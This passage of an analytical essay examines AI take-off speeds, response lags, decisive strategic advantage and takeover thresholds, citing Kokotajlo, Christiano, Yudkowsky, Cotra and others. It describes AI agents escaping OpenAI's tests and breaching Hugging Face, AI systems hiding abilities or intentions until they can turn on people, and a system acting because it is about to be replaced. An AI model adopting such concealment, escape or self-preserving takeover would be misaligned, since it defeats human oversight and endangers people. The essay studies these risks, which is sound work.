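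Seven months is quick for a public response, and it was possible partly because no legislature had to pass anything. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. By September 2026 Congress had done little about it, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The European Union did pass a broad law, the AI Act, but it took 39 months from proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, and most of its provisions were due to apply two years later. ChatGPT appeared halfway through those 39 months, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose AI models.

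| Response | Time taken | Shortest safe doubling time, tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI detects the agents' intrusion | 8 days | 2.4 days |
| Voluntary minimum standards fall due | 204 days | about 2 months |
| AI Act goes from proposal to law | 39 months | about 1 year |

If the dangerous quantity doubled every 22 days, as effective compute does in Aschenbrenner's scenario, only the first of these responses would come in time. Effective compute would grow about 600-fold in the 204 days before the voluntary standards were due, while world output, at its usual 3% a year, would grow by less than 2%.

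These lags may not be typical of an emergency. The incident killed nobody, and a worse one would probably have brought faster action. Governments can also move quickly when they already have the necessary powers. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that the Trump administration used export controls to restrain Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns. But the case was also unusually easy to handle, because OpenAI could see what its agents had done, was able to stop them, and told the public. Responding could take much longer if a system had copied itself onto unknown computers, or if a developer kept quiet.

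### When AI shortens the lag

Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face itself used AI to detect the intrusion and work out what had happened, which shortened its response. The company first tried leading models for the analysis, but safety rules meant to prevent misuse blocked the defenders' work because it involved malicious software. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines.

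In the threshold model, only the ratio of the lag to the doubling time matters. If AI makes a danger grow ten times as fast and the response ten times as fast, people are no worse off. The counterargument therefore holds if AI speeds up the whole response about as much as it speeds up the danger.

AI does not speed up every part of a response equally. A two-year lag might consist of six months to notice a problem, a year to decide what to do and six months to do it. If AI cuts the noticing to almost nothing and the doing to one month, but people still take a year to decide, the total falls only to about 13 months. With a twofold margin, the highest tolerable growth rate then rises only from 41% a year to about 90%.

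Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and the United States authorised the vaccine in December. Even an instant design would have saved only two days out of eleven months. Most of the remaining time went on trials, manufacturing and review, which AI might speed up somewhat but could not reduce to hours.

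A faster alarm can even make decisions worse. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that AI in military warning systems may detect activity sooner but leave officials less time to interpret it and consult one another, in places such as the Taiwan Strait and the Korean Peninsula. Officials may then feel pressure to take precautions before they understand the activity. In that case, the lag is shorter because they skip the interpretation and consultation that prevent mistakes.

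OpenAI's answer to the July incident includes safeguards that work at the speed of the agents. Automatic safeguards can reduce the lag to seconds for problems that people have foreseen, just as a fuse cuts off a current before anyone knows about the fault. People remain in control in the sense that they choose the rule beforehand. If the problem is new, someone must work out what the rule should be or leave that judgement to an AI system. If they leave it to an AI, the response is only as trustworthy as that AI, and people have given up some of the control that the safeguard was supposed to protect.

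Defences can also improve as threats grow. Suppose that attackers' abilities double every six months and defenders' abilities double every eight. The ratio between them doubles only every 24 months, so defenders have to respond to a gap that widens much more slowly than attackers' abilities grow. If defenders improve faster than attackers, the gap closes, however fast both are improving. Rapid progress alone therefore does not show that people will lose control. The danger also has to grow faster than the means of dealing with it, and for longer than people take to respond.

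People can also shorten the lag without any help from AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, in IST's *Q&A* (2026), describes a framework for tracking early signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers. That would help with noticing. A bill from two members of the House of Representatives would require developers to build "kill switches" that shut their models down rapidly, which would help with acting. Neither would do much about the year that people may spend arguing over what to do. (Slowing the danger itself is the other option.)

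### Trial and error

Rapid growth does the most damage if people get only one chance. If they can learn from mistakes and try again, they don't need to foresee every problem. This is the main reason some researchers are more optimistic about gradual progress.

Garfinkel has argued that if progress is gradual and AI systems tend to develop goals their makers did not intend, people should see signs of it well before the problem becomes catastrophic. They would then presumably stop building systems that kept failing this way, and would have time to work on solutions. Shah told AI Impacts that AI systems would probably fail in lesser ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction. His example was AI systems that treat some groups of people unfairly. Once someone noticed the problem, a great deal of research on fairness followed, and no one had to stop using AI.

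Shah applied the same reasoning to deception. He thought AI would almost certainly have to deceive people to cause their extinction, because otherwise they would notice and switch it off. He would be surprised if a system succeeded in deceiving them when no weaker system had been caught trying. He also stressed that the take-off he had in mind was gradual, but not necessarily slow in calendar time. Systems twice as capable as people would come before systems three times as capable, and so on.

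People need calendar time to learn from each step. If AI ability could be measured, and had to rise tenfold between the first clear failure and the point of no return, the rise would take 3.3 years with ability doubling every year. Developers who needed six months to understand and fix each failure could complete six rounds of trial and error in that time. If ability doubled every month, the rise would be just as continuous, but it would take only 3.3 months, and developers would not complete even one round.

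In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses "warning shots", cases in which fairly weak AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and people catch and correct them. Earlier warning shots are better because they are easier to contain and leave more time to learn from them. If highly capable systems arrive soon after the first serious warning, people have less time to use the evidence in research and policy. Carlsmith adds that some decisions, such as recalling a product, can be quick.

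He also expects that serious incidents could lead to wider corrections, such as new laws, product recalls, changes in safety standards and international agreements. Nuclear accidents contributed to countries such as the United States using much less nuclear power, and people have largely refrained from human cloning. Societies can therefore limit or give up a useful technology when it frightens or offends them enough.

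But Carlsmith thinks it is too optimistic to assume warnings will be enough even when progress is gradual. One reason is that developers may fix only the symptom. If they penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. Shah disagreed with other researchers on this point. He expected developers to look for the underlying problem, though he said evidence about how AI researchers handle failures could change his mind. OpenAI responded in both ways to the July incident. It first responded superficially, by blocking a known route and rebuilding the affected service, and the agents found another way out within days. After it understood the breach, the company delayed its largest training runs and put more effort into alignment training.

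More capable systems may also give fewer warnings. A system that understands people well enough to benefit from deceiving them may also understand when they would catch it. Carlsmith notes that the period of open misbehaviour could then be short or never happen. Developers might see fewer failures and conclude they had solved the problem, when they had only made it harder to detect. This weakens Shah's expectation that deception would come to light early, but only if a system could become good at hiding without first going through a stage of doing it badly.

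People may also learn the wrong lesson from a warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a disaster people survive will almost certainly come from an AI far weaker than superintelligence. If a terrorist used such an AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the real danger was misuse, and that they needed to build stronger AI to defend against it. That might be a sensible response to terrorism, but it would not prepare anyone for an AI that people could not control.

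A slower take-off offers more warnings and more time to respond to each, but any single warning may be easier to ignore. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) argues that an incident will prompt an adequate response only if, among other conditions, it comes early enough, happens suddenly, surprises people, is obviously connected to AI and turns people against further AI development. Armed drones and cyberattacks tend to fail some of these tests because people get used to each small increase. The post also points out that COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, led to surprisingly little preparation for the next pandemic.

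Climate change shows how long people can know about a danger without removing it. As Carlsmith recounts, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, the problem was still getting worse. Many countries and companies contribute to it, and each has reasons to leave the costs to others. AI developers are in a similar position if caution means falling behind a rival.

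Some writers think governments will act on AI without a disaster to prompt them. *Warning shots*, a post from August 2026, argues that AI differs from most other risks because a single incident could kill everyone, politicians included. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before they had seen one explode. The comparison supports the idea that governments can notice a danger early, but it also suggests they may be slow to agree on a remedy. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the details, and both built thousands of weapons.

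## How much faster must a leader be to overpower everyone else?

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first weapon in 1949, but did not use that lead to take over the world. If weapons had been improving 50 times as fast, the same four years would have mattered far more, because the Soviet Union would have faced an arsenal two centuries ahead of its own, measured at the actual rate of progress.

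A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one group or system to impose its will on everyone else. This danger depends on how fast the leader advances relative to everyone else. Even if people notice the problem at once and agree on a response, they may be too weak to carry it out.

Such an advantage is a severe risk if an AI system has it, or has quietly taken control of the company or government that has it. A country that conquered the world would not necessarily pose a severe risk, because people would still run it and their successors might run it differently. A dictatorship that used obedient AI police to stay in power forever is a borderline case, because a few people would still control the future.

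### Months ahead, multiplied by pace

Suppose a leader is L years ahead of its nearest rival, and technology is advancing s times as fast as it used to. The gap between them, in years of progress at the old pace, is

G = L × s.

A six-month lead equals 5 years of progress at the old pace if technology advances at 10 times that pace, and 100 years if it advances at 200 times that pace. Dividing the gap by the length of the lead, both in years, gives the pace needed to produce that gap, as a multiple of the old pace.

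| Lead on the calendar | Pace for a 5-year gap | Pace for a 30-year gap | Pace for a 100-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 times | 360 times | 1,200 times |
| 6 months | 10 times | 60 times | 200 times |
| 1 year | 5 times | 30 times | 100 times |
| 3 years | 1.7 times | 10 times | 33 times |

Which column matters depends on how large a gap it takes to win, and the evidence for that comes from past wars.

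### Gaps that decided wars, and gaps that didn't

Aschenbrenner's favourite example, in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but he estimates that its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

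Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years on superintelligence to be as decisive as the coalition's advantage, because he thinks a century of military progress would fit into less than a decade. At that rate, a little over 10 times the usual pace, a three-year lead would equal about 30 years of ordinary progress, but a one-year lead would equal only about 10. A leader one year ahead would need 20 to 30 times the usual pace to match the coalition's advantage.

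Malkasian, writing on the history of air power, notes that North Vietnam was the target of more bombs than Germany had been in the Second World War, yet air power was not decisive there. Laser-guided weapons arrived only at the end of the war. Strategists in the 1990s took the Gulf War as proof of a revolution in warfare, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (2025). With much better weapons than it had in Vietnam, the United States took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, but it then fought insurgents for years, and it left Afghanistan to the Taliban in 2021.

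A technological lead of 20 or 30 years can be enough to destroy an army in open desert but not to control a population. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because occupying armies have usually wanted the population alive and more or less cooperative, which gives insurgents leverage when they withhold cooperation. They would not have that leverage over an AI system that had no use for people.

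Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. North Korea is decades behind the United States in most military technology, but its small nuclear arsenal still makes attacking it extremely risky. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, because he expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Making a submarine slightly harder to find is much cheaper than building a system that must find every submarine on the same day. The technological gap needed to disarm a nuclear power is probably well over 30 years,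 though nobody has a good way to estimate it.

### Can a lead survive the acceleration?

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual take-off. Many people who expected a gradual take-off used to think that it ruled this out, because dozens of projects would advance together and no single one could out-invent the rest of the world. Kokotajlo assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance that a single project would be able to take over at 30% or more.

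Kokotajlo argues that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships, and the Germany of 1939 would have been overwhelming in 1910. He admits he is no historian, and the claim is easier to believe about battles at sea than about occupying every continent. But if it is roughly right, speeding everything up by 10 to 100 times shrinks the necessary lead from 30 years to between three years and about four months, which is a lead technology companies often have over their competitors.

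A project can stay ahead without out-inventing everyone else by using everything its rivals publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could do this for several years. Investors already tolerate long periods without profit, and he saw no reason for spying to become 10 or 100 times faster just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still finished its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

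Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had treated a lead measured in secret ideas as if it were measured in time. When everyone speeds up, a lead of the same number of ideas amounts to less time.

Suppose the world makes 100 useful discoveries a year, and the leader has 100 that its rival lacks, so it is one year ahead. Now progress becomes ten times as fast. Each year, 900 discoveries become public, the leader makes 100 more in secret and the rival makes 80 in secret. After a year, the leader is 120 discoveries ahead, a gap the rival could now close in about six weeks. Six weeks at the new pace equals about 1.2 years at the old pace, barely more than the original lead.

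So L has to be the lead that remains after the acceleration, and it is wrong to multiply a company's lead today by the future pace of technology. If both projects kept everything secret, they would be like two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, while the distance between them grows. The more the projects share, the more the lead shrinks.

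Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument had been wrong, and that a strong automatic force works against a decisive advantage when many groups contribute to progress. He still thought such an advantage was possible, and guessed that a single company would probably gain one if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years. Christiano, whose picture of a gradual take-off Kokotajlo had borrowed, agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company need not fight its government if it can use AI-assisted lobbying and activism to gain control of it.

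### Leaks, customers and trade

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether a country could gain a decisive advantage peacefully, by becoming almost the entire world economy. In its model, a larger economy grows faster because it can invest more in AI and robots. For example, suppose two economies don't trade, start with 60% and 40% of world output, and always grow at rates proportional to their size. By the time the smaller one reaches 2.5 times its starting size, the larger one has reached 10 times its own and produces 86% of the total.

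Trade changes the result, because if the United States stayed at about 25% of world output, the countries producing the other 75% could trade with one another and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Forethought finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share, since a gain like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take it to about 70%, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

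Copying is a harder obstacle for a leader to overcome. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model trained to reason at length, made similar systems much easier to reproduce, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built on American training methods for its R1 model. Competitors can also buy access to a model and train their own on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by spreading their technology abroad, for example by helping German factories build new machines in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is a group of allies extending today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian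 countries.

Leaks may become rarer as AI replaces the people who know the secrets. One reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argues that nobody can plant a human spy among AI systems doing research in a data centre, and that a developer could easily stop those systems from leaking. With a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small country might then outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The point about spies is a good one, but the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 make it hard to believe that AI staff will be easy to contain. Aschenbrenner, who expects a lead to be decisive, also thought security at American companies in 2024 was so poor that China could steal the important algorithms. If so, the lead might be close to zero, however fast AI progresses.

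### How fast would physical technology move?

In a 2026 post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that most disagreement about AI risk comes down to the other half of the formula, the pace of progress. She imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then compares how many years of progress, at the old human pace, people expect those fields to make in each calendar year.

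Cotra's fast and slow views resemble the two camps that 80,000 Hours describes. On the fast view, physical technology barely changes while AI improves itself, then makes centuries of progress within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Most sceptics expect research to speed up modestly, or just not to slow down.

How much a six-month lead matters depends on which of these views is right. If research goes one and a half times as fast, the lead amounts to nine months of technological progress, too little to matter militarily, but at 200 times as fast it amounts to a century. Cotra thinks a lead equivalent to centuries of weapons technology would probably be decisive. Her explanation of the wider disagreement is incomplete, because two people can expect the same pace and still disagree about whether AI systems will have harmful goals or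 whether rivals will keep up. But it does explain why some people who expect human-level AI within a few years are not very worried about it.

Cotra told Wiblin that the world of 2050 could differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers, a change she described as 10,000 years of progress. We can't put that number directly into the formula, because people made most of that progress far more slowly than they do today. A tenfold speed-up is a more common expectation. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

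### Single minds and whole societies

Grace questions whether superior intelligence would give an AI system much power. Like Hanson, she thinks people owe most of their power to what they inherit from society. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a somewhat larger share of the same technology, rather than technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century. Grace thinks that anyone who expects a system slightly smarter than a person to invent better weapons than a society can is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

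Grace adds that intelligence may not outweigh other advantages. AI systems may lack allies and a reputation for honesty, as well as the property and legal protection that Gleave mentioned. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa is not very influential. Some tasks also leave little room to improve on human performance. For example, AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead, because the weather is chaotic. AI systems should also be compared with people who have the best AI tools of the day, not with unaided people.

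This argument is strong against a single AI genius but much weaker against a large population of AI systems. Grace recognises this when she says that the total amount of new cognitive labour is what matters, and that nobody has established how much there would be. If the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people three years, it took 300,000 years of work, which a million AI workers could do in under four months even at human speed. In a Planned Obsolescence post about stages of automation, Cotra expects AI companies to have the equivalent of millions of researchers soon after AI contributes more to AI research than people do. We also can't learn much about a system that can copy itself a million times by comparing clever people with average ones.

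Extra thinking does not remove the need for physical production. In the Manhattan Project, for example, most of the workforce built and ran the plants that made the uranium and plutonium.

### Building the weapons

New designs change the balance of power only once someone has built enough of them. Rendall and colleagues mention the objection that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. If research went 200 times as fast but armies could replace their equipment only 10 times as fast as before, a six-month lead in research would soon put the leader's army ahead by about five years of equipment replacement at the old pace. Rivals could also see the leader building factories, so a frightened one could attack first.

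Production may also speed up, within physical limits. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo suggests that a superintelligent AI could convert car factories to make robots, much as governments converted civilian factories to make weapons in wartime. Unskilled workers could do the construction by following instructions from AI on their phones. Cyberattacks and engineered diseases require far less manufacturing than tanks, so a lead in those areas could matter sooner.

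An AI system acting against people would lack the millions of workers that a leading state already has, unless it could persuade, pay or force some people to help. In January 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed watching for self-sufficient AI, meaning a population of AI systems that could keep making copies of itself if every human died. Such a population would need its own robots, mines, power plants and chip factories. An AI that killed everyone before AI was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and probably will within ten.

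The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of that happening within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026), he argues that robots lack anything as good as the human hand, break down too often and cost too much to repair. He expects that building hundreds of millions of humanoid robots would take another 10 to 20 years after the first fully capable one. He also argues that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is in the heads of its staff and not in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that better AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AI might skip ordinary robots and design tiny machines that reproduce themselves, as bacteria do.

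Lee has watched promising robots spread slowly, which is a good reason to doubt the ten-year forecast. But this is less reassuring about control than about extinction, because an AI system could take power while people still did the physical work. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. Lee thinks it will stay much higher for a long time because people will still be needed on site, for example when a machine gets stuck at a mine in Chile.

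*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives a median forecast of late 2034 for when AI will matter more than human workers both for producing AI and for winning wars. Cotra's median for a similar milestone, which leaves out war, is mid-2032. She adds that once people only get in the way of production, countries will rely on fully automated militaries, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. They would not then need a lead over other AI systems, as long as they acted together.

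### A lead that people only imagine

Governments may act on a mistaken belief that one of them has a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two countries can easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead. If one country believes the other will soon be able to destroy its nuclear weapons, it may be quicker to use them in a crisis. They also note the view that espionage would make any lead short-lived, but a government that expects to lose its deterrent next month may act without waiting to see whether the lead lasts.

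*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and pausing as a game between two states. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how harmful a catastrophe would be and how uncertain the technology is. In some cases both states would prefer a joint pause to a race, but each races because it fears the other would exploit a pause. Fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead can therefore speed up the development that makes such a lead possible.

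### The dangerous range

If progress speeds up to no more than about five times the old pace, the danger of a leader overpowering everyone else looks small. Even a three-year lead would equal only 15 years of progress at the old pace, which is less than the coalition's advantage over Iraq, and the lead would be hard to keep secret for that long.

At 10 times the old pace of progress, a three-year lead would be worth 30 years at the old pace. That could be decisive against a country without nuclear weapons, but the leader would have to stay three years ahead throughout the acceleration, which Kokotajlo's correction makes unlikely unless the leader does much of the world's research itself. The danger becomes serious at around 30 to 60 times the old pace, where a lead of six months to a year is enough to create the same 30-year gap. At 100 to 200 times, such a lead is worth a century, and it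 would be rash to count on nuclear weapons to deter the leader. These speeds refer to weapons and other technology already built, so research might have to go considerably faster. The thresholds could also be several times too high or too low, since the 30-year benchmark comes from a handful of wars.

If output grew 30 times as fast as today, measured by doubling time, it would double about every nine months. In the extreme overnight case, 234 years of ordinary growth happen in one day, about 85,000 times today's pace. If weapons could somehow improve that fast, a three-hour lead would be equivalent to a 29-year lead at today's pace.

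## Can AI be catastrophic without a jump or a surge in growth?

Technology would probably have to advance tens of times as fast as it used to for a lead of a few months to let one country or company overpower the rest. But AI could also become dangerous at much slower speeds. Its abilities might grow smoothly until they passed a threshold at which its behaviour changed. AI systems might take control before they had much effect on the economy. Or people might hand over so many jobs and decisions to AI over many years that they could no longer take them back.

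### A smooth cause with an abrupt effect

Yudkowsky's usual example of a threshold is the Chicago reactor from his debate with Hanson. He described the reactor at length in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). Its multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further atoms that each splitting uranium atom causes to split. If k is below 1, every chain of splits dies out, after an average of 1 / (1 − k) splits.

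| Multiplication factor (k) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Chains of 10 splits on average |
| 0.99 | Chains of 100 |
| 0.999 | Chains of 1,000 |
| 0.9994 | Chains of about 1,700 |
| 1.0006 | The reaction doubles every two minutes |

k rises by only 0.12% between the last two rows, but the result changes completely. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, had calculated that the pile would reach k = 1, the point where the reaction sustains itself, between its 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place, his team pulled out a control rod a little at a time. After every pull but the last, the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the last, it kept rising, and the team let it grow about 16,000-fold in 28 minutes before shutting the reactor down. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a reactor explodes if k exceeds 1 by just 0.65%.

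The comparison concerns a single nuclear pile that goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive. As AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out, it has nothing to do with the power of nuclear weapons. For AI, k would be the number of further improvements, of similar value, that each improvement leads to. Progress would still depend on people if k were just below 1, but would sustain itself if k were just above 1. Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI would grow less regularly than a reactor, because nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

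The table also shows a weakness in the comparison. Chains became a hundred times as long between k = 0.9 and k = 0.999, so anyone who knew what to measure could see the threshold coming. If AI research works the same way, it should speed up before AI can carry on alone. How much warning that gives depends on how fast k rises. People would have plenty of time to notice if k took ten years to rise from 0.9 to 1, but almost none if it took a week.

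One reader of the 2008 post objected that Fermi had a theory that predicted where the threshold was, while Yudkowsky had no such theory for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares treat that ignorance as another reason to worry, since Fermi stopped in time only because he understood what he was building. The lack of a theory is a good reason to be cautious near a possible threshold, but it isn't evidence that the threshold exists.

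### When waiting stops paying

In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay about slow take-off, and the two then argued about it online. The transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) describes a different kind of threshold, which doesn't require self-improvement.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI's incentives can change abruptly even if its skill at hiding what its actions mean improves smoothly. An AI with goals that people would want to stop it from pursuing might be able to hide 95% of what its actions mean. It does nothing suspicious, because the other 5% would give it away. A slightly better system that is very confident it can hide everything acts on its goals.

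Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system values successfully turning on people at 100, continuing to cooperate at 90, and a failed attempt at 0. It gains by turning on them once its chance of success passes 90%. If that chance starts at 85% and rises by one percentage point a year, the system cooperates for five years and turns on people in the sixth. Its abilities haven't jumped, and the economy need not have grown any faster than usual.

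If an AI waits until it is able to attack, the waiting could itself keep growth down. In his summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, so its best plan is to wait a year and appear less intelligent than it is. People would then see disappointing progress just before the catastrophe.

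Christiano argues that an AI would find it hard to hide its abilities for long, because developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and that training should weed out systems that hold back. Such training does less to stop an AI from hiding its intentions, since a system can do excellent work on every task it receives while waiting for a better moment to act on those intentions.

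When a system acts also depends on how much it has to lose. If its developers are about to replace it, carrying on as before might be worth only 10 to it, and it would gain by acting at any chance of success above 10%. Most such attempts would fail. In a world of many different AI systems, some would probably act too early and alert everyone to the problem. Yudkowsky's scenario is more likely if the most capable systems are near-copies of one another, because they would then all tend to wait for the same moment.

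This route to catastrophe requires no sudden jump in ability and little speed, but it does require a system that has harmful goals, can win, and can hide its intentions for as long as it waits. Hiding them is harder over ten years than over ten days, because developers have time to run more tests and learn more about how their systems work.

### What weaker systems would already have done

Christiano's main reply to all threshold arguments is that any dangerous system would be preceded by others almost as capable. If one system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then years earlier another could have done so in a month, and would have got there first. People would have a strong reason to build the earlier systems. A company able to raise the money for an AI that could take over the world could have raised half as much six months earlier for a weaker AI that would make enormous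 profits.

Yudkowsky doubts that 95% of a technology gives even 10% of its effect. Chimpanzees have nearly all the machinery of the human brain but have never got a spacecraft a tenth of the way to the Moon. A year before Bitcoin appeared, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. Alexander describes an AI that improves at a steady rate, with its IQ tripling every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 changes everything in society.

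Christiano thinks the chimpanzee example is misleading because evolution was not selecting for skill with technology. Alexander compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because nobody had tried to sell anything before. AI companies are trying hard to make their systems useful, so they are unlikely to overlook an easy change that would make them ten times better.

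That is a good answer for useful abilities. But Christiano also observed that features of a technology often change rapidly when nobody is trying to improve them. AI companies compete to make systems that write good software or answer customers' questions, not systems that are good at seizing power, so the ability to seize power could appear suddenly as a by-product of other abilities that grew smoothly.

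The two also disagreed about where the dangerous system would come from. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence of sudden progress included AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Christiano thought AlphaGo showed what happens when a large company enters a field of individual programmers, and he expected nobody to be able to do the same once the industry was investing trillions. Yudkowsky replied that heavy spending on a field does not mean heavy spending on every idea in it. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, cost almost nothing compared with what people were spending on transport.

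Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet to settle their disagreement and nearly found one in AI coding tools, which at the time were close to useless. Christiano predicted that the tools would improve smoothly, earn less than $10 million a year at first, and then double their revenue every year. Yudkowsky would not predict anything so definite. Progress in these tools was fairly continuous, as Christiano expected, but much faster than he predicted. Five annual doublings would have brought revenue to at most $320 million, and the leading tools now earn billions of dollars a year.

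Christiano nevertheless agrees that the end could be abrupt. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that there was a good chance of a sudden "coup" in which AI systems permanently disempowered people, leaving them little opportunity to resist. He expected the world to be transformed beyond recognition within years, and perhaps months, of AI having large effects. But he denied that everything would look normal beforehand. He thought that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with advanced nanotechnology, other AI systems would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically sped up research. He also denied that becoming smart enough to improve itself was a crucial threshold for an AI, since systems would get better at that gradually.

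So the leading defender of continuous take-off thinks a sudden takeover is still possible, but that continuity would give people a few years of obvious upheaval in which to prepare for one.

### Losing control before growth speeds up

Christiano often measures that upheaval by world output, which he also uses to define a slow take-off. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that world output is the wrong measure to watch. He thinks the point of no return is what matters, and that it could easily come years before growth speeds up.

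He reasons that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of better AI, probably of different abilities, and that each would follow after its own delay. Suppose AI becomes able to transform the economy in 2028, but companies need five years to put it to use. In 2030 a more capable AI appears that could take power, and it needs one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2031, before the surge in growth that would have come in 2033, even though the economically useful AI existed first.

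Kokotajlo gives several reasons why an economic transformation might take longer than a seizure of power. Companies have to design new products and robots, test them, and build factories, often while competing with established firms that paid for their factories long ago. AI also has to become cheaper than human workers before it can replace many of them, but a single AI that advised a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day.

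An AI might not have to win a war or an election either. Its most determined opponents may be a few safety researchers, and it could be enough to persuade officials to ignore them. If its developers' safety method had failed, the AI would only need to convince the people in charge that the method had worked, which many respected people would probably already be saying.

People could also lose control without any AI acting against them. Kokotajlo suggests that rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret and off the market, or that AI propaganda might damage public reasoning so badly that societies could no longer solve hard problems. None of these scenarios is very likely by itself, but only one has to happen for his argument to hold. He claims only that the point of no return and faster growth are loosely connected, not that the first will certainly precede the second.

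He finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Yet world output grew by only about 0.3% a year in the two centuries or so before 1820, and it did not begin to grow much faster until the nineteenth century. That was about three hundred years after the conquest of Mexico, so a surge in world output could not have warned people there.

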